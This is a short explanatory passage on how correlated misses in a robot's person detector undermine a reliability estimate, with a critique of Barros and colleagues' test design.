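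Suppose a robot stops when its detector finds a person in at least three of five images, and the detector has a 1.6% chance of missing the person in each image. If the misses are independent, the robot overlooks the person in about 0.004% of encounters, which would meet the aircraft system's limit. But if the detector misses the same person in all five images, for example because they are crouching, the robot overlooks 1.6% of people, 80 times the limit. Barros and colleagues recorded four images a second, so many neighbouring images probably showed nearly the same scene, and their test doesn't distinguish between these two cases.
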